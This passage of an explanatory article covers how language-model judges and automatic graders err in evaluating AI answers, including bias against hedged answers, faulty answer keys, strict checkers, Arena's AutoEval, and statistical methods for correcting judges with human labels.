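Hedged wording made every judge reject more answers, both correct and wrong. GPT-4o rejected about 160 more correct answers and about ten more wrong ones. The effect was smaller for answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, where GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers rose from 11.1% to 17.7%.

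People hardly reacted to the hedges. Three people who marked 100 plain answers matched the recorded verdicts 87.3% of the time, and three others who marked hedged versions matched them 87.0% of the time. With so few answers, the test could have missed a difference of several points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's.

Some of the judges' rejections are defensible. The most common hedges included "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a strict marker might reasonably refuse credit for an answer that starts that way. The hedge "seems unlikely" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A hedge is ordinarily also a sign that an answer may be wrong, but these judges had the correct answer to compare with, so they didn't need to use hedges to judge correctness.

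The bias against hedging is strong enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, it won 22.8%. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that training a model to express uncertainty had made it much worse.

Neither remedy reduced the rejection of correct hedged answers. The warning that expressions of certainty or doubt "may be deceiving" may itself have encouraged distrust. Asking the judge to reason first more than doubled these rejections. Both remedies made the judge accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct hedged ones, which hurts honest models. Reasoning did help when the judge had to choose between two answers. Llama 3 70B chose a hedged correct answer over a plain wrong one 87.1% of the time with reasoning, up from 72.0% without it.

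### Judges that don't know the answer

Judges are also unreliable on questions they cannot answer correctly themselves, and giving them a correct reference answer largely solves this problem. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions, such as how a telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts, along with worked answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. An answer with any wrong part was marked wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of cases where the annotators reached no clear verdict.

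GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. The table shows its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, when it had to pick the correct one of two answers.

| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's help, GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and its own wrong answer made its judgments worse. Developers are likely to have this problem when they use a judge to evaluate a stronger model, because the stronger model's advantage lies in the questions the judge can't answer.

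Expert references reduced both kinds of error, but they cost money, since writing and checking each question and answer took about an hour. Having people check a model's answer instead costs less and works nearly as well. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given expert references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers after people had confirmed them, and 0.46 when given no reference.

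In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge given a reference answer wrongly flagged 4.4% of correct answers, and its balanced accuracy of 0.919 implies that it missed about 12% of wrong ones. This accuracy is partly due to the task being easy, since a correct answer often just repeats the reference. For summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, giving the judge a reference led it to flag more correct sentences, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

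Leaving out reference answers causes the opposite problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings bunch near the top of the scale, because most answers look good on their own. Adding more judges does little to make up for missing knowledge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated 73 of the 84 mistakes that another automatic grader had made with high confidence.

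### Answer keys that are wrong

A reference helps only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges edited references that looked right but led to a wrong final answer. Kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 without any reference. The judges accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones because they didn't match the reference. With an unrelated reference, taken from another question, kappa was 0.50. Occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and didn't follow it.

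A judge may reject a correct answer if its reference answer is wrong. This is a practical danger because 15 of 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or badly reasoned. Having GPT-4 solve each problem before judging, as in MT-Bench, only works when its solution is right.

By 2026, models were good enough that when one seemed to make a mistake, the error was often in the answer key. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of physics problems written by experts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. The experts then found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra had been right in all of these cases, and only one failure remained.

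Answer keys generated by programs also contain mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a tax test whose instructions say that a certain amount cannot fall below zero. The program that calculated the reference answers did not apply this rule. Applying it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, so a model that followed the instructions could have lost marks on 9% of the test.

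*From Small to Large* (2026) looked for faulty answer keys in medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 questions, including the 107 that all twelve models had missed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, still rejected it or found it doubtful in 125 cases. At least eight models had given the same answer on 94 of the 107 questions, and 59 of those 94 keys failed the audit. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed the ranking. Faulty keys therefore affect estimates of a model's accuracy more than comparisons between models.

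Models did all of this auditing, so if the auditor shares a mistake with the models being tested, it will reject a correct answer key and accept a wrong answer. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong also misses cases where a model's answer and the key contain the same mistake, so those wrong answers stay accepted. The medical audit partly guarded against this by including 60 questions that every model had "solved".

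### Strict rubrics

A marking scheme can be too narrow even when its facts are right. The *New Yorker* stories failed 15% of the tests in *Art or Artifice?*, and only 64% of the verdicts on originality of form were passes. If the tests were independent, requiring a story to pass all 14 would reject about nine in ten of these stories. Requiring only eight would accept nearly all of them, along with about 3% of Claude's stories. The tests overlap, so the real shares would differ. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore count passes and treat no single test as essential.

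Counting how many rubric criteria a text passes gives it no credit for a merit the rubric leaves out. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an argument by Zou and Xu that a rubric fixes its criteria in advance, while good creative work can succeed in ways nobody anticipated. They propose training a model on experts' written reasoning instead of giving it a list of criteria.

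Whether a judge is too strict depends on which examiner it is compared with. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8 marks, while three LLM judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the candidate had never cited the decisive section of the law. The judges were far too lenient by that examiner's standard but slightly harsh by the standards of the other two.

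### Right answers in an unexpected form

The strictest evaluators are often simple programs that compare an answer with the key. They may not recognise the key's formula when it is written another way. When experts regraded physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they found that such programs caused most of the rejections of correct answers to sound questions.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often this happens in mathematics. A small DeepSeek model answered more than 250,000 problems four times each, and a widely used checking program rejected 226,000 of the answers that were in the required format. Two language models reviewed the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of these themselves and found that 199 were correct. The true share may be higher, because an answer counted as correct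 only if both models accepted it. The checker probably rejected only about a tenth of all the correct answers, but most answers were correct, so that tenth made up more than a third of its rejections.

The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

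These rejections slow down training. In the method Xu and colleagues used, a model writes eight answers to each problem, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If the checker marks all eight wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in training this happened with 50% of the problems, but all eight answers were actually wrong for only 35%.

A small language model, TinyV, can provide a second check by reviewing only the answers that the program rejects. It added 6% to the cost of training. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model trained this way and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came on one test, made up of questions chosen because their answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8.

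A second check of this kind can never cause more good answers to be rejected or fewer bad ones to be accepted. Suppose it accepts 90% of the good answers it reviews and 10% of the bad ones. In the earlier example, where the first check rejected 180 good and 40 bad answers, the second would recover 162 good answers and let in four bad ones. If only 10% of the chatbot's answers were good, the same two checks would recover 18 good answers and let in 36 bad ones.

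## Arena's AutoEval: predicting human votes and correcting the prediction

Arena needs days of votes to rank a new chatbot reliably. In September 2025, it began to mark the scores of some newly released models as "preliminary". On 30 July 2026, it launched AutoEval, which predicts how visitors would vote and ranks a new model in under an hour. The leaderboard labels such a score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

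### Fractional votes from a reward model

AutoEval depends on a reward model that Arena trained on millions of its visitors' votes. If it gives answers A and B the numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$, AutoEval converts them into a probability with the softmax function:

$$P(\text{B beats A}) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If answer A scores 1.6 and answer B scores 2.0, the predicted chance that a visitor prefers B is 60%. This prediction uses the Bradley–Terry curve, applied to single answers instead of whole generators.

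To rate a new model, AutoEval has it answer real prompts from Arena, each of which another model has already answered. The reward model scores both answers. In the example, AutoEval would record 0.6 of a win for B and 0.4 for A. Arena adds these fractional votes to the human votes on other models and calculates scores in the usual way.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score the models released after that. The rank correlation between the AutoEval scores and the later live scores was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals.

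A high correlation is easier to reach when some of the models are weak, so the results for pairs of models are more informative. Among more than 40 test models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their live scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. If the 90% figure includes pairs more than 15 points apart, accuracy for gaps of 10 to 15 points must be lower than that figure. Even so, these gaps are small. With a 10-point gap, people prefer the better model only about 51.4% of the time, and detecting that preference would take roughly 4,600 direct votes between the two models.

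Arena also describes what makes votes hard to predict. People's expectations change, and as models improve, the differences between their answers become subtler. A tie can mean that both answers were good or that both were bad. In a long conversation, the final vote may depend on something several turns earlier. Arena says that ties and calibration need explicit modelling, but gives no details of its method.

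Even a reward model that predicted human votes perfectly would reproduce voters' mistakes, including their tendency to be swayed by style.

### Trained reward models and prompted judges

Arena reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models prompted as judges. The prompted judges had trouble choosing when two strong answers were each better in some ways. The reward model can learn from the votes how Arena's visitors trade helpfulness against accuracy, which is hard to convey in a prompt, even one that instructs the judge to value both.

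According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), other developers also often choose a judge trained for the task over a prompted frontier model, because the trained judge performs better at a smaller size and is less prone to common biases.

A prompted judge is more flexible, though. A developer who cares about legal accuracy can easily change the prompt, while a reward model trained on votes still predicts votes. Predicting votes and judging accuracy need separate tests. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for both kinds of evaluator, with 16,038 human preferences from Arena and a separate set of 81,760 answers whose correctness a program can check.

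### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Most developers don't have millions of votes, but they can still use fractional votes with a prompted judge. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, June 2026) tested this with eight open-weight judges and 55 models from Arena. Each judge read about 25,000 battles, with the answers shown in both orders, and scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The difference between the two answers' average scores, $s$, measures how strongly the judge prefers one answer.

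The usual method keeps only the winner of each comparison, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Ratings calculated this way put the models in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but exaggerated the differences between their scores. The average error was 45.9 points, enough to make two evenly matched models appear to have win rates of 57% and 43% against each other.

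Kargi and Salinas replaced each verdict with a probability:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how far a given score difference moves the predicted chance of winning from 50%. They fitted it to human votes between the other 54 models, so no vote on the model being rated could affect the result. With $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of half a point gives a 56% chance of winning, and a lead of four points gives 88%. The average error fell to 17.9 points, and the order of the models hardly changed.

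The table gives the average difference between the judges' rating and the human rating.

| Models, by human rating | Using verdicts | Using probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | −61 | +12 |
| Second quarter | −12 | +8 |
| Third quarter | +36 | +4 |
| Strongest quarter | +40 | −24 |

Kargi and Salinas attribute the improvement to the information in the score differences, but one of their experiments suggests that most of it comes from making the judges less decisive. A judge that always picks the more popular answer turns a 60–40 preference into 100–0, and fractional votes undo some of that exaggeration. When Kargi and Salinas ignored the score differences and counted every win as 0.75 for the winner and 0.25 for the loser, the average error was 17.5 points, about the same as with probabilities in that experiment (17.8). They chose 0.75 after seeing which value worked best, which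 a developer without human ratings couldn't do.

### An interval for the remaining error

An average error of 17.9 points doesn't tell a developer how far off the rating of one particular model might be. Kargi and Salinas therefore add an interval, using a method called split conformal prediction. It needs a group of $n$ calibration models that have both a human rating and a judge's rating. For each of them, one calculates

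$$S_i = \frac{|\text{judge's rating}_i - \text{human rating}_i|}{\text{SE}_i}$$

where $\text{SE}_i$, the standard error, is how much the judge's rating varies when one resamples that model's battles. One then sorts the $n$ values and takes the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as $q$. With 27 calibration models, $q$ is the 26th smallest value. The 90% interval for a new model is its judge's rating plus or minus $q$ times its own standard error. If $q$ is 3 and a new model has a rating of 1300 with a standard error of 12, the interval runs from 1264 to 1336.

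If the new model is drawn from the same population as the 27 models, its value of $S$ is equally likely to take any of the 28 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 26/28 (93%) chance of being among the lowest 26, in which case the human rating lies inside the interval. This holds whatever the size or distribution of the judge's errors.

It does assume that the new model is exchangeable with the calibration models, meaning that nothing about it makes its error likely to be larger or smaller than theirs. The 90% is also an average over all new models, so coverage could be 98% for ordinary models and 70% for the strongest ones, whose ratings were furthest off in the table above.

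When Kargi and Salinas split the 55 models at random, which makes them exchangeable by design, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time. The intervals' median width was 74 to 143 points, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 points when the ratings came from verdicts. Even an interval 74 points wide can't separate two models 20 points apart, so this method is better for estimating a model's approximate rating than for choosing between two close versions.

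### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A developer who can collect some human votes on the new model can measure the judge's bias directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the choice this developer faces: the few items with human labels give a noisy estimate, and the many items with only a judge's verdict give a biased one. (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also discusses an alternative that treats the judge as a faulty measuring instrument.) Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Let $s$ be 1 if a person prefers the new model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict on the same item. With $N$ judged items and $n$ further items that both have labelled, the estimate of the human win rate is

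$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

Suppose a judge gives the new model a win rate of 62% on 10,000 items. On another 200 items, the judge gives it 61% and people give it 55%. The judge therefore overestimates the win rate by about six points, and the corrected estimate is 62 + (55 − 61) = 56%.

The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s - \tilde s)}{n}}$$

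The judge's 10,000 verdicts alone give an estimate with a margin of one point, but that estimate is wrong. If the judge and people agree on 80% of the 200 human-labeled items, the corrected estimate has a margin of 6.2 points, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 62%. Having the judge evaluate a million items instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin only to 6.1 points, while collecting 800 human labels instead of 200 would reduce it to 3.2.

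A poor judge can even make the estimate worse than the human labels alone, which have a margin of 6.9 points here. The solution is to multiply every judge's verdict in the formula by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \lambda \tilde s_j)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the average of the human labels. The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones, and software can estimate it from the labelled items. The table shows the margins for the same example at three levels of agreement.

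| Agreement on the 200 items | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ | Human labels needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.6 points | 6.4 points | 235 |
| 80% | 6.2 points | 5.6 points | 307 |
| 90% | 4.4 points | 4.2 points | 540 |

In practice the savings have been modest. Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied the method to Bradley–Terry scores, using 3,355 comparisons from MT-Bench with both human and GPT-4 verdicts. The correction made each human label worth 1.20 to 1.25 labels. (The paper is separate from Arena's AutoEval, although Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, was one of its researchers.)

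The estimate is unbiased only if the labelled items are a fair sample of all the items. If people label mostly easy questions, the correction measures the judge's bias on easy questions. Most versions of the method also assume that earlier votes don't affect which items people see next, but Arena has shown new and top-voted models more often than others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (November 2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier votes do affect what people see.

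A developer can also calculate in advance how many human labels a given precision requires, using a method from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). The paper recommends keeping expert ratings as the standard for subjects such as safety and mental health, where ratings involve value judgments.

### The limit on what correction can save

A better correction formula can't save many more human labels when the judge is weaker than the model it evaluates. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that correction in this case saves at most half of the human labels, however many items the judge evaluates.

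The theorem concerns a model whose answers are good with probability $b$, and a judge whose good-or-bad verdicts match the human labels with probability $a$. It makes these assumptions:

- The judge is better than a coin but no more accurate than the model, so $0.5 \le a \le b$.
- Both the labelled items and the judged items are random samples from the same population.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the prompts.

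For example, suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are good, and the judge classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly. In the best case for the developer, the judge accepts 800 answers, all of them good, and rejects 200, of which 100 are good and 100 bad. The developer can then rely on every acceptance, but a rejected answer is as likely to be good as bad.

The proof depends on how much uncertainty about the human label remains after the judge's verdict. Let $R$ be the probability that an answer is good given the verdict, which is 1 or 0.5 in the example. The variance of the human label is $b(1-b) = 0.09$ before the verdict and, on average, $\mathbb{E}[R(1-R)] = 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$ after it. The ratio of these variances is 1.8, so with unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased estimate from 100 human labels is as precise as one from 180 human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao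 bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to prove that no unbiased estimate can do better.

It remains to show that the ratio never exceeds 2. Imagine guessing whether an answer is good by calling it good with probability $R$. This guess is wrong with probability $2\,\mathbb{E}[R(1-R)]$. There are only four fixed ways to guess from a yes-or-no verdict: follow it, reverse it, always say "good" or always say "bad". Under the theorem's assumptions, each of them is wrong at least as often as the model is, which is $1-b$. Guessing at random only mixes these four, so it can't do better than the best of them. Therefore $2\,\mathbb{E}[R(1-R)] \ge 1-b$, and

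$$\frac{b(1-b)}{\mathbb{E}[R(1-R)]} \;\le\; \frac{b(1-b)}{(1-b)/2} \;=\; 2b \;\le\; 2$$

If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the saving can exceed this limit. With $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$, although the best possible saving can be well below that. For example, when a model is wrong on 20% of items and its judge on 5%, $2/\varepsilon$ is 8, but with yes-or-no verdicts each human label is worth at most four. A judge can make fewer mistakes than the model when judging is much easier than answering, for example because the judge has a reliable answer key, or when a strong judge evaluates a small, cheap model.

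Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the value of a human label more than doubled only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting a large Llama model give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the value in every case, but it still did not double when the model judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Evaluating each subject separately could also help, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. But when Claude judged GPT-4, the value more than doubled in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

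The theorem covers many factual tests but not a close contest between two chatbots. There a model wins about 50% of the votes, and a judge that matches 70% of them counts as more accurate than the model. The savings are small anyway. If the judge's errors fall equally on both sides, its correlation with the votes is $2a - 1$, and each vote is worth

$$\frac{1}{1 - (2a-1)^2}$$

votes. For a judge that matches 70% of votes, about the best rate in the November 2026 study of Arena battles, this is 1.19. Doubling the value of a vote would take a match rate of 85%. Because voters disagree with one another, even a perfect judge may not reach that.

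### New models unlike the old ones

AutoEval's reward model and the conformal intervals both rely on how people voted on earlier models. Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's error on the new model, so it works even if that model is unlike any before it. But it needs human votes on the new model, which a developer doesn't have on release day.

It is unclear how soon intervals calibrated on earlier models become unreliable for newer ones. Kargi and Salinas calibrated their intervals on models that had appeared on Arena by each of three cutoff dates in May 2025 and tested them on later arrivals. The intervals still contained the human rating 93% of the time, but the cutoff dates all fell within three weeks. Coverage dropped to 71% when they applied $q$ from one Arena collection to a second with newer models, and to 82% when they applied it to votes from a French-language site. Recalculating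 $q$ from human ratings in each new setting brought both back to about 94%.

The constant $\beta$ transferred well for the five judges tested. Kargi and Salinas left out two Qwen judges because their score differences barely predicted what people on the French-language site would choose. Even when fitted to the French votes, $\beta$ was very small for both. For Qwen3.5-27B, using probabilities instead of verdicts reduced the average rating error on those votes from 83 to 48 points, but it also lowered the rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.66, which the average error alone would not show. A very small $\beta$ pushes all the ratings closer together, which removes large errors but also much of the ranking.

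A worse problem can arise when models are better than the judge, because it can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. Model A gets those 80 questions right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. Model A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, while model B scores 85 because it shares only 5. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge reverses the ranking of all models that are right on every question it gets right. Correcting the judge's scores with human labels helps little here, because it reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125.

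A reward model trained on votes does not grade answers by comparing them with its own, so it won't necessarily fail in this way. But if a new model is better in a way that was rare in earlier answers, the reward model will have had few votes from which to learn that people value it. A developer can also exploit the reward model's mistakes unintentionally. Training a chatbot on Arena votes may involve a similar reward model with similar mistakes, and AutoEval would then overrate the chatbot, as AutoRank seems to have overrated the translation system trained with related metrics.

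For models on the public leaderboard, live votes will eventually correct such errors. But Arena also suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool before a full live evaluation. A good model that AutoEval leaves off the shortlist gets no votes, so the mistake goes unnoticed, as with translation models rejected for low BLEU scores. Sending a few randomly chosen rejected models to live voting would show how often this happens.
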